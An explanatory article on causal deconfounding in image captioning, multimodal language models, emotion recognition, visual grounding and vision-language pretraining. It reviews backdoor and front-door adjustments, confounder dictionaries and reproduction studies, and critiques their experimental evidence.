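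The order of training and averaging also matters. The 0.64 for the circle comes from estimating the probability of a zero separately for each position and then averaging the two. Yang and colleagues instead begin by training the averaged output directly against the human captions. If a network received only the shape readings and learned from the digit labels in that way, its best output for a circle would be 0.80, because 80% of circles are zeros. The terms inside the average could take any values that produce 0.80, without necessarily matching the real proportions on the left and right. To prevent this, the training has to use each image's actual confounder value.

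## How does the method work in image captioning, and what did it gain?

In 2020 Yang and colleagues tested both adjustments by adding modules to two captioning systems, Up-Down from 2018 and AoANet from 2019. The Up-Down experiments are more informative because they compare several versions with different modules.

Up-Down's encoder is the object detector pre-trained on Visual Genome, which outputs one feature vector for each region of the picture. Its decoder writes the caption one word at a time. Before each word, the decoder combines the average of the region vectors with the previous word and its own previous output. A recurrent network, which carries information forward from word to word, turns these into a context vector of 1,000 numbers. In a step called attention, the decoder compares the context vector with each region and computes a weighted average of the regions, giving the most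 weight to those that match well. Finally, a softmax assigns a probability to each of 10,369 possible words.

### Averaging over 80 object names

The backdoor version adds a confounder dictionary, a list of concept vectors that stands in for the confounder. Each vector is the word embedding of one of MS COCO's 80 object category names, such as "apple" or "skateboard". Word embeddings place words with similar uses close together.

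A module called EXPT, short for "expectation", takes a weighted average of these vectors. It multiplies the context vector with each one to get a matching score, turns the scores into weights with a softmax, and adds up the weighted vectors. This is almost the same arithmetic as attention, except that the vectors come from a list that is the same for every picture instead of from the current picture.

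Suppose the dictionary contained only "apple", "banana" and "skateboard", with matching scores of 2, 1 and 0. The softmax would give them weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the decoder would receive a vector that mixes the three in those proportions. The backdoor formula weights each concept by its share of the dataset, which can be counted from the labels. EXPT learns its weights, and nothing in its training pushes them towards those shares.

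The list is also a crude stand-in for a dataset. A photograph of a kitchen can contain a dozen of the 80 objects, so it doesn't belong to a single stratum. The list has no colours, so it can't capture the red apple problem, which comes from the combination of an object and a colour. Sorting pictures by whether they contain an apple wouldn't change the share of apples that are red.

### Common-sense facts as the mediator

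The full system, DICv1.0, uses the front-door adjustment, which needs a mediator between the picture and the caption. Yang and colleagues took the mediator from ConceptNet, a public database of common-sense facts. Each fact is a triplet of subject, relation and object, such as "Apple Is Red".

The triplets come from a ConceptNet search for the nouns, verbs and adjectives that appear more than 20 times in the MS COCO captions. Discarding triplets that contained words outside the captioner's vocabulary or had a low weight in ConceptNet left 9,590. An EXPT module averages these using both a context vector and the image region the decoder is attending to, so for a picture of an apple it should retrieve facts about apples.

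In the front-door argument, the mediator only passes on the effect of the picture, and a separate average over other pictures' features is meant to remove the bias. By this argument, ConceptNet can help counter a bias towards red apples even though it contains "Apple Is Red". If the apple is green, the module would ideally give more weight to a triplet about green apples, but that requires the features to show the colour clearly and ConceptNet to contain such a triplet.

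Averaging over other pictures' features requires a second dictionary, because MS COCO's standard training set has 113,287 pictures, far too many to process for every word of every caption. An algorithm compresses their visual features into 10,000 representative vectors, and another EXPT module averages those vectors.

The choice of triplets creates a further problem. The key words used in the search came from the captions, so they affect both which facts are available and which words the captions contain. They are a common cause of the mediator and the caption:

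> triplets ← key words → caption

Yang and colleagues block this path with a third dictionary, which holds the vectors of 1,342 key words. They assume these words are observed and can be adjusted for, but acknowledge that one could instead treat them as another unobserved confounder. That would require another mediator, and they suggest repeating the whole procedure at that level.

The last layer before the softmax thus receives four vectors: the attended part of the picture and the averages of the triplets, visual features and key words. The dictionary entries are trainable, although the EXPT modules learn at a tenth of the speed of the other layers. An entry that starts as the vector for "apple" can therefore drift away from that meaning.

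### What the experiments measured

The captioner first made 35 passes through the data, learning to predict the human captions. It then made another 65, learning to write captions with high CIDEr-D scores. CIDEr-D measures how closely the short word sequences in a caption match those in human captions of the same picture, with more weight on sequences that are rare in the dataset. Scores can exceed 100.

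Yang and colleagues tested on 5,000 pictures held out from MS COCO under the standard Karpathy split. Besides CIDEr-D, they reported CHAIRs, the share of captions that mention at least one object absent from the picture. They also checked whether words for gender, attributes and actions agreed with the human captions.

| Version | CIDEr-D | Captions with an absent object | Gender accuracy | Attribute accuracy | Action accuracy |
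|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up-Down | 125.3 | 13.7% | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| With 80 object names (backdoor) | 126.9 | 11.2% | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| With triplets only (no adjustment) | 126.5 | 12.3% | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| With triplets and visual features (front-door) | 127.6 | 10.5% | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Full system, with key words as well | 128.2 | 10.2% | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.59 |

CIDEr-D rises by only about 2%. More impressively, captions that name absent objects fall by about a quarter, and attribute accuracy improves by 16 percentage points. These two results are also more persuasive because the captioner was trained to maximise CIDEr-D, not these measures.

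Yang and colleagues calculated accuracy separately for each word and then averaged the results, so rare combinations count as much as common ones. Suppose 90 of 100 skateboarders in the test pictures are men. A captioner that always writes "man" would be right 90% of the time but would score only 50% on this average, because it is always right for men and always wrong for women. The word accuracies are therefore the best evidence in the experiments that the captioner relies less on which things usually occur together.

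Twenty people also ranked captions from Up-Down, the backdoor version and the full system by how well they matched the picture, with ties allowed. They found that the full system's captions matched better. However, they ranked only 50 captions, and the comparison didn't include the version that has the triplets but no adjustment. It therefore can't show whether people preferred the full system's captions because of the adjustment or just because of the additional information from ConceptNet.

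### Where the gain came from

The full system raised CIDEr-D by 2.9 points. Triplets without any adjustment contributed 1.2 points, adding the visual features contributed 1.1, and adding the key words contributed 0.6. For captions with absent objects, the triplets account for 1.4 of the 3.5 percentage points and the visual features for 1.8.

Yang and colleagues conclude that extra knowledge alone is not enough and that the adjustments are useful. One comparison supports this quite well. The backdoor version, which used only 80 object names, did better on every measure in the table than the version with 9,590 triplets and no adjustment. If only the amount of knowledge mattered, the version with the triplets should have done better.

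But the two versions also differ in content. CHAIRs covers only MS COCO's 80 object categories, which also make up the backdoor dictionary. Direct access to those object names could help a captioner choose among them, even if the module doesn't deconfound anything.

Each module also makes the network larger. The dictionary of visual features alone has ten million trainable numbers, and it comes with its own recurrent network. A version with an equally large dictionary of random vectors would help separate the effect of the adjustment from the effect of size, but none of the five versions has one. If random vectors gave the same improvement, the causal explanation would be hard to maintain.

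The comparison between the adjustments has a similar problem, because the front-door version had about 19,500 more dictionary entries than the backdoor version. The two versions therefore differ in dictionary size as well as formula, but Yang and colleagues take the front-door version's higher scores as a sign that front-door adjustment is preferable when the confounder is unobserved.

It's also unclear how reliable differences of a point or two are, since the comparison gives one score per version and doesn't show how much scores vary between training runs. Up-Down's published CIDEr-D score was 120.1, but Yang and colleagues got 125.3 when they reimplemented it. That 5.2-point difference has nothing to do with deconfounding, and it is nearly twice the full system's gain. They rightly used their stronger version as the baseline in the table above, but on MS COCO's online test they compared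 their system with the published Up-Down. The gap there was 6.2 points (124.1 against 117.9), and much of it probably comes from the better implementation.

The modules also improved AoANet, which was a stronger system to begin with, raising its CIDEr-D on the same online test from 124.0 to 126.2. Without the second stage of training, Yang and colleagues' version of AoANet scored 120.1 on the Karpathy split, compared with 119.8 for the best competing system. The advantage over other captioners therefore depends on how the systems were trained, and can be very small.

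Other systems came close without an explicit causal adjustment. SGAE, a 2019 captioner that represents a picture as a graph of objects and their relations, reached 127.8, 0.4 below the full system built on Up-Down. Yang and colleagues argue that such captioners already approximate the front-door adjustment, because the object graph is an intermediate step between picture and caption. They classify much of the earlier captioning literature by which part of their causal graph each system resembles. This helps organise the field, but it makes the causal claim harder to test, because good results from a system with an object graph count as support, while worse results can be put down to a weaker approximation.

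### Does the module cut the link?

The trained captioner computes its weights from the context vector, so they can still depend on the picture. The decoder puts the average of the region vectors into the context before every word, including the first, when there is no earlier text to summarise. A picture of an apple can therefore produce a context vector that gives most of the weight to "apple".

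In their supplement, Yang and colleagues defend using the context. In their graph, the context is a common cause of the image features, the mediator and the caption. They argue that the paths through the context are blocked because its value is already known when the decoder chooses a word.

The arrow from context to features seems to point the wrong way. The decoder calculates the context from the features, so the context is an effect of the picture, and Pearl's backdoor condition rules out adjusting for such effects. There is still some reason to draw the arrow this way, because the context also influences which regions the decoder attends to.

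Making the weights independent of the context would bring back the fixed vector that Yang and colleagues wanted to avoid. The module has to depend on the picture to be informative, but the adjustment was supposed to remove that dependence.

The module may still reduce shortcuts. The average usually mixes several concepts, so a picture of an apple might also bring in a little of "banana" or "bowl" and weaken the influence of the most common description. This would be closer to regularisation, which keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely. One could learn more by comparing the module's weights for pictures with and without apples. If the weight on "apple" is high in one case and close to zero in the other, the link between the picture and the concept remains.

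### A route around the mediator

The front-door adjustment has a similar difficulty. It requires the picture to affect the caption only through the mediator, but the captioner's last layer also receives the attended part of the picture directly. Information can therefore reach the caption without passing through any ConceptNet triplet.

Yang and colleagues justify the direct input by noting that the attended vector is also a sample of the visual features, and the front-door formula does average over visual features. But the formula weights each picture's features by their share of the whole dataset, so the current picture would count for about one part in 113,287 if every training picture had distinct features. The captioner instead takes the current picture's features as a separate input.

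Removing this input would make the network fit the formula better, but it would probably make the captions worse. The triplets express general facts about apples, tables and people, so a captioner that could use only them would lose most of what distinguishes one picture of apples from another, such as that there are three apples or that one has rolled under the table.

The assumption also does not match how the captions were written. The people who captioned MS COCO described what they saw in the photographs, without consulting ConceptNet. Even if every signal in the network passed through the triplets, the photographs would still have influenced the human captions by other routes. The front-door formula estimates a causal effect only when the mediator carries the effect in the process that produced the data, which does not depend on the network's design.

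### Testing on pictures from the same collection

The 5,000 test pictures come from the same collection as the training pictures and have the same mix of objects, colours and activities. A captioner that writes "red apple" because the phrase was common in training will therefore usually match the human captions.

A successful adjustment can even lower the score on a test like this. In the invented example of zeros and ones, an ordinary classifier that can use both shape and position labels everything on the left "zero" and everything on the right "one", and it is right for 90% of new pictures from the same source. The adjusted classifier uses only shape and is right for 80%. It would do better than the ordinary one if someone moved the digits, but it scores lower on the in-distribution test because it ignores position, which still helps predict the digit there.

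Removing useful correlations alone is a hard way to explain why the captioning scores went up. Captioners are far from making the best possible use of their training data, so a module could also improve them by helping them find the right word, adding knowledge about how objects relate, or keeping them from fitting chance patterns in the training captions. The balanced word accuracies suggest that some of the improvement comes from relying less on shortcuts, but CIDEr-D can't separate these explanations.

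### Captioning after 2020

Transformers, which are networks that rely mainly on attention, soon replaced recurrent decoders like those in these experiments. In 2022, *Show Deconfound and Tell* argued that most transformer captioners may still learn the dataset's biases.

Captioning is now one of many tasks for general-purpose models that handle both pictures and text. Yang and colleagues had hoped that deconfounding would take fewer resources than training on ever larger collections. They noted that their captioners, trained on about 100,000 pictures, were competitive with VLP, a model pre-trained on three million. The modules added two or three CIDEr-D points to two captioners of that size and period, which is weak evidence of what they would do for a model with far more training data and no fixed list of object categories.

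## How are the concepts estimated when nobody has labelled them?

Most concepts in the captioning experiments came from existing lists, such as MS COCO's object categories. Most other possible confounders have no such list. People who photograph a picnic don't usually record that the scene was full of trees, so a researcher who suspects that the trees affect a model has to detect them in the images.

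Without a list of confounders, a researcher can build a confounder dictionary by dividing the data into groups that stand in for the strata, then representing each group by a vector. The groups can be based on object classes, visual similarity, the wording of a text, or the labels that a model is likely to confuse. A network can train with any list of vectors of the right length, so smooth training is not evidence that the groups are meaningful.

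### Averaging by object class

The easiest way to form groups is to use an object detector's labels. Wang and colleagues did this in 2020 for Visual Commonsense R-CNN (VC R-CNN), a network that learns region features by predicting neighbouring objects. For example, it has to predict a chair from the region that shows the table next to it. Each dictionary entry is the average of the region features for one object class, and the network adjusts its predictions by averaging over the classes.

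The entry for "chair" therefore represents what chairs look like in the dataset, whereas the word embeddings used in captioning represent how people use the word. But the average may include more than chairs, because a rectangle around a chair often contains part of a table, and averaging many such rectangles keeps whatever they have in common.

*Causal-LLaVA* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied class averages to LLaVA, a multimodal language model that takes in pictures as well as text and answers in text. The aim was to reduce invented objects, such as the chairs and coffee cup that a model may describe around an empty table. In LLaVA, an image encoder, already trained and kept fixed, turns the picture into vectors. A small network called the projector converts these into the kind of vectors that represent words, and a language model uses them to write the answer.

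To find where the association arises, they first averaged the vectors for "dining table" and for each of the ten objects that most often accompany it in the training data, then plotted the averages. The points showed little clustering after the encoder but lay close together after the projector, which learns from LLaVA's own training data. This makes it plausible that the training data produces the association. However, the plots reduce each vector to its few main directions, and they cover only tables and cars.

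The visual dictionary holds one vector for each object class, averaged from 5,000 training examples. These vectors have to come from LLaVA's projector, so Hu and colleagues first trained an ordinary version for a tenth of one pass through the data. The entries therefore come from a model that had already started to learn which objects go together.

One module adds a weighted average of the entries to the projector's output. Another does the same at the end of the language model, where it also uses a dictionary of averaged text vectors. The weights depend on the current image and text. The captioning researchers made the same compromise to avoid a fixed vector.

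With a language model of 7 billion parameters, the share of captions that mention an absent object fell from 33.0% to 30.9%. The projector module alone lowered it to 31.9%, and the language-model module alone lowered it to 32.7%. With the newer LLaVA-1.5, the share fell only from 52.1% to 51.4%. For the original LLaVA, the researchers also doubled the batch size (the number of examples processed at each step) and halved the learning rate in the first stage of training, which may account for some of the difference.

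A test called POPE, which asks yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture, gives a better idea of why the model improved. In the random version, the absent objects are arbitrary, while in the adversarial version they often accompany the objects shown. If the modules cut the links between objects that occur together, they should help most with the adversarial questions, but they helped least there. Across the three models tested, scores rose by 0.8 to 1.0 points on the random questions and by 0.3 to 0.7 points on the adversarial ones. This looks more like a small general improvement than the removal of particular associations.

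### Clustering the surroundings

Class averages are of little use when the suspected confounder isn't an object. *Context De-confounded Emotion Recognition* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2023, led by a different Yang from the captioning work) studies systems that judge a person's emotion from a photograph. These systems often use the surroundings as well as the person, because the face may be blurred or turned away. In the EMOTIC dataset, most training pictures with a lot of vegetation show people with positive emotions, so a model may misjudge an unhappy person among trees.

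Yang and colleagues used a network to identify the type of scene in each picture. They took the 200 most frequent scene types for an emotion and checked how often each occurred with and without that emotion. In EMOTIC, about 45% of the scene types for happiness appeared only in pictures with happiness or only in pictures without it. Some of this could be chance, since a scene type with only three pictures will often show the same pattern.

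To build the dictionary, they black out the person whose emotion the system has to recognise, but leave other people in place. A network pre-trained on Places365, a dataset of scenes, then turns each picture into a vector of 2,048 numbers. K-means groups these vectors. It starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each vector to the nearest, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Each final centre becomes a dictionary entry d, and its weight P(d) in the backdoor formula is the share of training pictures in its group.

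If the person were not blacked out of the picture, the groups could form around smiles or postures, and adjusting for those would remove evidence that the system should use. For EMOT-Net, a simple emotion-recognition system, mean average precision on EMOTIC was 27.9% without a dictionary and 30.9% with one, but 29.9% when the person was not blacked out.

The network that produces the vectors made a larger difference. With a network pre-trained on ImageNet, whose labels mostly describe objects, the score was only 28.7%. Yang and colleagues conclude that scenes approximate the confounder better than objects do, which seems reasonable. Their claim that the method doesn't depend on a well-chosen network is harder to accept, because with VGG-16, an older network, the score was 28.8% and the gain from the dictionary shrank from 3.0 points to 0.9.

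Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024) extended this work in *Towards Context-Aware Emotion Recognition Debiasing from a Causal Demystification Perspective* and tried two other clustering algorithms, which changed the scores by little more than a tenth of a point. The features given to the algorithm evidently matter far more than the choice of algorithm.

The average score also hides large differences between emotions. For EMOT-Net, the score for anticipation rose from 57% to 94%, which accounts for almost half of the total gain across 26 emotions. Scores for ten emotions fell. The researchers attribute this to the module intervening too strongly when an emotion has few examples and little confounding.

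Fear doesn't fit this explanation well. In EMOTIC, a third of the scene types for fear were entirely or almost entirely on one side, so there should have been plenty of confounding to remove. But the score for fear dropped in four of the five systems that Yang and colleagues tested, including from 15.7% to 9.0% for EMOT-Net.

### Inferring a hidden cause from the wording

Sometimes the suspected confounder is too vague to locate in the picture. *Deconfounded Visual Grounding* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2021) studies systems that receive a picture and a phrase, such as "the brown sheep looking at the camera", and have to mark the object it describes. Sheep tend to be near the centre of the training pictures, so a system can learn to mark the centre whenever a phrase mentions sheep. Verbs and prepositions cause similar errors. For example, objects described with "corner of" tend to be small,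 so the system marks too small an area.

The common cause might be photographers' habits or general common sense, and nobody can list the values of either. Huang and colleagues therefore used the "deconfounder", which Wang and Blei introduced in *The Blessings of Multiple Causes* (2019). This method relies on the fact that when a hidden common cause affects several observed causes, it makes them correlated.

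Suppose researchers know which drugs each patient takes but not how ill the patients are. Severe illness makes several drugs more likely, so their use correlates. The researchers can look for a substitute variable Ĝ that accounts for these correlations, meaning that the causes are independent of one another once Ĝ is fixed:

> P(R₁, …, Rₘ | Ĝ) = P(R₁ | Ĝ) × … × P(Rₘ | Ĝ)

R₁ to Rₘ are the observed causes, which are drugs in this example and features of the phrase in visual grounding. If Ĝ left out a confounder that affects two or more of them, those causes would still correlate after fixing Ĝ, and the equation would be false. So when the equation holds, Ĝ can replace the hidden confounder in the backdoor formula. A confounder that affects only one cause doesn't produce this correlation, so the method has to assume that no such confounder exists.

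Huang and colleagues use BERT, a pre-trained language network, to turn each phrase into 768 numbers. They then train an auto-encoder, a network that compresses these to 64 numbers and approximately reconstructs the original 768 from them. The 64 numbers serve as Ĝ, and K-means groups those of all training phrases into a small dictionary.

Each entry weights the words in a phrase differently, and the grounding system uses the plain average of these weighted versions. Unlike the emotion and LLaVA modules, this module uses the entries only to set the weights and never adds them to the output. Huang and colleagues also keep the entries fixed, which prevents the drift that was possible with the trainable entries in captioning.

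This implementation doesn't meet the conditions of the theory very well. The auto-encoder learns to reconstruct the 768 numbers accurately, but nothing in its training makes them independent once Ĝ is fixed. The numbers also aren't separate causes, as drugs are, because nobody can change one without changing the rest of the phrase. A fixed rule computes Ĝ from the phrase, so each phrase occurs with only one value of Ĝ, and the data lack the overlap that backdoor adjustment requires. Huang and colleagues themselves describe recovering an unobserved confounder as ill-posed in general, meaning that the data don't determine a single answer.

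Their module still raised the accuracy of a simple grounding system from 61.6% to 69.5% on RefCOCOg, a dataset with fairly long phrases. Accuracy was slightly lower, at 68.6%, when the auto-encoder included image features. The researchers suggest this happened because these features keep changing while the grounding system trains, so the dictionary no longer matches them.

Other comparisons showed much smaller gains. On the same RefCOCOg test, a stronger system that also learned the outlines of objects gained 0.8 points. On Flickr30K Entities, where many phrases are as short as "a man", the simple system gained only 0.3 points. Huang and colleagues argue that longer phrases contain more bias to remove. But longer phrases also give the module more words to weigh against each other, so we would expect the same pattern even if the module only helped the system use the words better.

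### Using the labels to sort the clusters

The methods so far treat every group in the dictionary as part of the confounder. *Explicit Modeling of Causal Factors and Confounders for Image Classification*, a 2026 conference paper by Wu, Meng and colleagues, presents a method called EMCM that instead uses the class labels to separate useful groups from confounding ones. One of its two datasets, VireoFood-172, contains about 110,000 photographs of 172 dishes, many of which share ingredients. Texts accompany the training pictures but aren't available when the system classifies a new picture.

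EMCM first uses Grounding DINO, a detector that finds regions matching a text prompt, to cut out patches such as tomato slices or chunks of pork. K-means then groups similar patches from the whole training set. The method computes each cluster's purity, the share of its patches that come from the most common class. If 85% of the patches in a cluster come from one dish and the threshold is 80%, the cluster counts as pure, and its centre becomes a "causal factor" for that dish. Clusters below the threshold supply the confounders.

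For each picture, EMCM finds the mixed clusters that the picture's patches belong to and combines the clusters' centres into one vector. It trains this vector to predict all the dishes found in those clusters, which ties the confounder to a set of easily confused labels. It then subtracts the vector from the whole picture's features, and what remains should help distinguish the dish from similar ones. A separate part of the system uses the pure clusters to strengthen distinctive features.

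| Version | Accuracy on VireoFood-172 |
|---|---|
| Whole picture only | 88.5% |
| With patches | 90.5% |
| With patches and pure clusters | 91.2% |
| With patches and confounders | 91.5% |
| Full system | 92.5% |

About half of the total gain comes from adding patches, which requires no causal argument. The confounder part adds about one point to that.

Purity measures how well a patch predicts the label, not whether it is a confounder. If white plates were equally common with all dishes, their cluster would be mixed, but they would create no misleading correlation. The opposite mistake, treating a confounder as causal, is more serious. If 90% of the blue-water patches in a dataset came from pictures of sea turtles, EMCM with a threshold of 80% would treat blue water as a causal factor for "sea turtle" and strengthen the shortcut that deconfounding is supposed to remove.

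The purity rule is better suited to ambiguous evidence, such as an ingredient found in many dishes, but it can still fail there. Wu and colleagues show a case in which the system gave too little weight to tofu, because both mapo tofu and braised tofu contain it, and then relied too heavily on the soup base.

### Names and sizes

The four dictionaries with published tests differ greatly in size, and their builders checked different things.

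| Dictionary | Number of entries | What one entry stands for | Tests of other sizes | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal-LLaVA | One per object class | Average vector of a class | None | No |
| Emotion recognition | 128 or 256, depending on the dataset | Group of similar surroundings | 64 to 1,024 entries, with the best results at 128 or 256 | Yes |
| Visual grounding | 10 | Group of similar phrases | 5 to 20 entries, all better than no dictionary, with no further gain after 10 | No |
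| EMCM | 1,024 to 4,096, including pure clusters | Group of similar patches | Accuracy between 91.1% and 91.2% | No |

Only the class averages in Causal-LLaVA and VC R-CNN have names from the start. Someone could look through the pictures in each of the 256 groups of surroundings and try to name the group. "Forest" and "party" would be plausible names for groups based on Places365 features, but a group might also reflect dim lighting or a camera angle. Yang and colleagues show that the method changes how pictures from parks, markets, hospitals and stations cluster inside the emotion system, but not what each dictionary entry represents.

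The ten groups of phrases are even harder to interpret. Together they have to cover everything people wrote about the training pictures, so each must be very broad. They might separate people from animals, or just short phrases from long ones. Many of EMCM's patches show a recognisable ingredient, so a person could probably name many of its clusters. A name makes it possible to check an entry. If the entry for "chair" responded mainly to tables, anyone could see the mistake, but nobody can say what an unnamed entry, such as entry 147, should respond to. Some other methods build their entries from text prompts, which gives each one a name in advance.

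The size tests are also difficult to interpret. Too few strata should harm a real backdoor adjustment, because pictures with different values of the confounder end up in the same group. If ten groups of phrases work as well as twenty, the confounder may be simple, or the benefit may have little to do with the groups. For emotions, the best size was smaller on CAER-S, a dataset taken from 79 television shows. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the dataset's limited range of settings, which makes sense if the entries do represent surroundings. However, they chose each size by its results, and one of their datasets, GroupWalk, has only a training set and a test set, so the choice there may have fitted the method to the test pictures.

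EMCM's test of different numbers of clusters may not cover its confounders, because the accuracy with 2,048 clusters, 91.23%, is exactly that of the version with pure clusters and no confounder part. The test does show that the sorting of patches into pure and mixed clusters is fairly stable. As the number of clusters rose from 1,024 to 4,096, the share of patches in mixed clusters stayed at about 39%, even though the share of clusters that were mixed fell from 83% to 57%.

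### Random vectors and a fixed vector

The captioning experiments did not include a control with random vectors, but Yang and colleagues ran one for emotion recognition, on both EMOT-Net and EmotiCon, a stronger system. They also removed each of the two weights that their module applies to an entry. One is the entry's share of the training pictures, which the backdoor formula requires. The other is an attention weight that depends on the current picture and is not part of the formula.

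| Version of the module | EMOT-Net on EMOTIC | EmotiCon on EMOTIC |
|---|---|---|
| No module | 27.93 | 35.28 |
| Full module | 30.88 | 39.13 |
| Random vectors | 26.56 | 35.12 |
| Without shares | 30.63 | 39.05 |
| Without attention weights | 30.05 | 38.53 |

Both systems scored lower with random vectors than with no module, so adding trainable parts to the network was not enough to improve it. This is the best evidence for any of these dictionaries, but it doesn't show that the entries are confounders, because informative vectors could be more useful than random ones for many reasons. A stricter control would use the features of 256 randomly chosen pictures, which contain the same kind of information but don't divide the data into strata.

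The results without attention weights are hard to reconcile with the causal explanation. Without those weights, the module adds the same vector for every picture, which an ordinary bias could also do. Yet this version kept 2.1 of the 3.0 points that EMOT-Net gained from the full module, and 3.3 of the 3.9 that EmotiCon gained. On CAER-S, it kept only 1.0 of EmotiCon's 2.5 points.

A fixed vector contains no information about the surroundings in a particular picture, so most of the gain on EMOTIC seems to come from something else, perhaps the extra layer that the module adds before the final prediction, or a difference in how the network trains. Removing the shares, the only weights that come from the backdoor formula, lowered the score by just 0.25 points for EMOT-Net and 0.08 for EmotiCon.

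This also makes the random control harder to interpret. Random vectors combined with attention weights add noise that varies from picture to picture, and this noise may have lowered the scores. Without attention weights, random vectors would produce a fixed vector, as the cluster centres do. If that version also scored about 30% with EMOT-Net, the contents of the dictionary could account for only the remaining 0.8 points.

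## Are the estimated concepts really confounders?

A dictionary's contents may be useful without being real confounders. In *Critical Analysis of Deconfounded Pretraining to Improve Visio-Linguistic Models*, Cornille, Laenen and Moens (2022) investigated this for DeVLBert, a model that learns from images and text using confounder dictionaries. They compared its calculations with the backdoor formula, retrained it alongside the model it extends, and checked the confounders it selects against human judgements.

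### What DeVLBert adds

DeVLBert extends ViLBERT, a 2019 transformer that processes words and image regions in two streams that exchange information. In pre-training, ViLBERT learns to predict hidden words and regions from the rest, and to predict whether a caption matches an image. Engineers then fine-tune it, or train it further, on a particular task.

Training a model to fill in gaps rewards it for using any association in the data, whatever its source. *DeVLBert* gives the example of instruments and shirts, and suggests "person" as their common cause. The pre-training data, Conceptual Captions, consists of about three million pictures from the web with descriptions taken from the same pages. The later tasks use captions and questions that annotators wrote, so associations from the web may not hold in those tasks.

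DeVLBert therefore adds another pre-training task. It uses two dictionaries, one with an average vector for each of 1,600 object classes and one with a vector for each of 156 common nouns. For a word such as "umbrella", a module sums the entries, weighting each, as in emotion recognition, by how well it matches the word and by its share of the data. The module then has to predict "umbrella" from this sum alone. DeVLBert drops the module after pre-training, so it can help only through its effect on the rest of the network.

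In image retrieval, the model must find the picture that matches a sentence. DeVLBert ranked the right picture first for 61.6% of sentences, compared with 58.2% for ViLBERT. Without fine-tuning, the figures were 36.0% and 31.9%.

Its developers tried four designs. The one they kept departs furthest from the backdoor formula because it doesn't separate the cause X from the outcome Y. Two designs that separated them by running the network twice scored between 25% and 30% without fine-tuning, below ViLBERT. The developers suggest those designs needed more training. They also say their goal was features that work on new data, rather than strict causal inference.

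### From the formula to the module

With several confounders, the backdoor formula sums over every combination of their values. Suppose we want to know whether umbrellas make puddles more likely, and the confounders are rain clouds and sprinklers. The formula has four terms, one each for pictures with both, with only a rain cloud, with only a sprinkler, and with neither. DeVLBert's module has only one term per confounder, for the case where it is present.

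Cornille and colleagues show that the shorter sum matches the longer one under two assumptions that the developers had not stated. The mixed vector must distinguish every combination of confounders, and the confounders must be independent of one another.

The second assumption seems unnecessary for the sum itself. If rain clouds appear in 30% of pictures and sprinklers in 10%, the average vector is half of 0.3 × "rain cloud" + 0.1 × "sprinkler", however often the two appear together. The shortcut does require a score that is linear in the vector. A sprinkler would then have to add as much to the score for "puddle" in the rain as on a dry day, which is hard to believe.

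A more serious mismatch is that the formula concerns two variables, such as umbrellas and puddles, and a confounder that affects both, while DeVLBert's module starts from a single word or region and predicts that same word or region. Cornille and colleagues therefore say the module looks for causes of one variable rather than confounders of two. Even that seems too strong, because the training rewards any mixture that lets the network recognise "umbrella" again, whether its entries are causes, effects or neither.

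### Retraining both models in the same way

The original comparison favoured DeVLBert in ways unrelated to confounders. DeVLBert's developers trained it for 24 passes through the data and hid more image regions during the second half, while ViLBERT had only 10 passes. They also tested the best saved version of DeVLBert but the last saved version of ViLBERT.

Cornille and colleagues trained both models five times each, using DeVLBert's training schedule. They had only 2.9 million pictures because some of the web links no longer worked. They also tested the version DeVLBert's developers released, which isn't the one that produced the published results.

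| Version | Retrieval, fine-tuned | Retrieval, not fine-tuned | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViLBERT, as first reported | 58.2% | 31.9% | 70.6% |
| DeVLBert, as first reported | 61.6% | 36.0% | 71.1% |
| ViLBERT, retrained | 62.1% ± 0.6 | 34.2% ± 1.2 | 70.5% ± 0.4 |
| DeVLBert, retrained | 61.1% ± 1.0 | 35.2% ± 1.0 | 71.1% ± 0.1 |
| DeVLBert, public version | 61.6% | 37.4% | 70.9% |
| DeVLBert without shares | 61.1% | 34.1% | 70.8% |
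| DeVLBert with dependent shares | 63.7% | 32.4% | 70.3% |

The ± figures are standard deviations across the five runs. For question answering, Cornille and colleagues list the originally reported scores of 70.9% and 71.5%, but those come from a different set of test questions.

ViLBERT's fine-tuned retrieval score rose by 3.9 points with the new schedule, more than DeVLBert's originally reported advantage. Without fine-tuning, DeVLBert stayed one point ahead, which is within the variation between runs. Cornille and colleagues conclude that there was no noticeable improvement.

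For question answering, that conclusion is a little too strong. DeVLBert's lead of 0.6 points is as large as the one first reported, and about three times its standard error. The lead could still be due to chance, because there were three tasks and only five runs per model. Even if it is real, a small gain on one task is much less than DeVLBert seemed to offer.

The last two rows of the table test the part of the module that comes from the backdoor formula. One version leaves out each entry's share of the data. The other replaces it with how often the entry appears alongside the given word or region, which brings back the dependence that the adjustment is supposed to remove. If deconfounding caused the gains, the second version should do worst on all three tasks. It had the lowest score of any DeVLBert version on two of them, but the best score on fine-tuned retrieval.

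Cornille and colleagues trained each variant only once, so the differences are hard to interpret. But neither variant was consistently worse, and removing the shares made little difference in emotion recognition too. Cornille and colleagues suggest that the dictionary acts as regularisation by pulling each vector towards the average for a class. No reply or second reproduction is widely known.

### Asking people what causes what

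To test whether DeVLBert selects real causes, Cornille and colleagues built a list of causal relations between objects. The 1,600 object classes form 2.56 million ordered pairs, so the researchers chose 1,000 pairs whose objects were strongly correlated. Crowdworkers judged whether the presence of one object in a scene causes the presence of the other, or whether something else causes both. Five people labelled each pair, and they kept the 595 pairs on which at least four agreed.

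Some of the workers' answers are easy to accept, such as that a person causes a shirt to be present, or that a table and a man have a common cause. Others use the word "cause" loosely, such as that a man causes an arm or a shirt causes a sleeve. Workers apparently agreed that a coffee cup and monitors have a confounder, but they disagreed on whether it was a table, an office or a coffee shop.

The researchers then used DeVLBert's attention weights to rank the labelled objects for each image region. They measured mean average precision, which is higher when the true causes rank higher. A random order scored about 0.70. The retrained DeVLBert scored 0.81, and the version without shares scored 0.80. The public version and the version with dependent shares scored 0.68 and 0.65, below the random order, yet one had the best retrieval scores in the table without fine-tuning and the other had the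 best with it.

Four versions are too few to measure a correlation between finding causes and doing well on tasks. But they show that a model can do well while ranking causes no better than chance, which undermines the proposed explanation for DeVLBert's success.

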